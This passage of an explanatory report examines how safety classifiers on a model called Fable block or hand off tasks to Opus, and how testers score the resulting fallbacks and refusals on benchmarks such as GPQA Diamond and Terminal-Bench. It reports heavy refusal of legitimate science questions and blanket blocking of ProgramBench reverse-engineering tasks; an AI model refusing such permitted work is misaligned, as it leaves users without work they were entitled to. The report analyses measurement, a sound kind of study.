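| 20.9% | Attempts at programming tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Anthropic |
| About 35% | Long tasks in Agents' Last Exam | The test's evaluators |
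| Nearly 100% | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Vals AI, a testing company |
| 100% | Tasks in ProgramBench | A chart in The Batch |

Much of the difference comes from the subject matter. ProgramBench gives an agent a compiled program and asks it to rebuild the source code, and Anthropic's cyber classifiers block all tasks of this kind. Anthropic therefore published no separate ProgramBench score for Fable, and the 100% in the chart may reflect this policy rather than a count of individual runs.

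The flag rate also depends on whether flags are counted per request, per session or per task. Suppose a classifier flags 0.5% of requests at random. About 5% of sessions with 10 requests would include a flag, compared with 26% of agent tasks with 60 requests. The same classifier would look about five times as strict on the agent tasks.

Each of these figures also includes any requests that the developer meant to flag, so none is a false alarm rate. Someone deciding whether to use Fable would learn most from running their own typical tasks and counting the fallbacks.

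### Scores that combine two models

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each fallback in a separate log event, so testers had to search the logs to see which model had done each task. Testers who used the API without the fallback got refusals instead and had to decide how to score them. In Yang's test of safety judges, an older model answered some of the batches, which caused a similar problem.

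Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable, one using Opus's answers to the questions Fable refused and one counting every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% with Opus's answers and ranked second. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th, so it must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods gave almost the same result, 75.14% and 74.92%, so readers could not detect the science refusals from the index alone.

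Mythos 5, which lacks Fable's extra classifiers, scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond in Anthropic's own test, so the low score doesn't mean the model is bad at science. The low score measures what a customer would get without the fallback, while the 93.18% measures the service with it. A tester has to decide which to measure and publish that choice with the score.

Testers can also leave out every task in which Opus took part. Agents' Last Exam did this and found that Fable passed 22.8% of tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%, compared with 22.0% and 24.0% when the switched tasks were included. This gives a cleaner comparison of the models, but only on subjects that the classifiers allow. It is of little use for judging how the models would handle a scientist's work, because science questions caused many of the switches.

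The number of fallbacks doesn't show how much they lower a score. On Terminal-Bench, Mythos scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and Fable scored 84.3% with fallback in 20.9% of attempts. If those attempts had been a random sample and Opus had matched its average on them, Fable would have scored about 86.9%. Its score may have been lower because the classifiers flagged tasks where Mythos had the biggest advantage, or because Opus did worse when it took over partway through. Chance could also explain the gap, since the scores for Mythos and Opus each come from only 445 attempts. On SWE-bench Pro, another programming test, the safeguards made almost no difference, with Mythos scoring 80.3% and Fable 80%.

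Artificial Analysis included Opus's answers in Fable's score and later labelled the result "with fallback". According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index and Fable scored 60 with fallback. Customers can use these scores to choose between the two services, but not to judge which underlying model is more capable, because Fable's score includes answers from a weaker model.

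The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable because it didn't want its private questions to fall under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. It offered to publish results if it could test the model without Anthropic keeping the questions.
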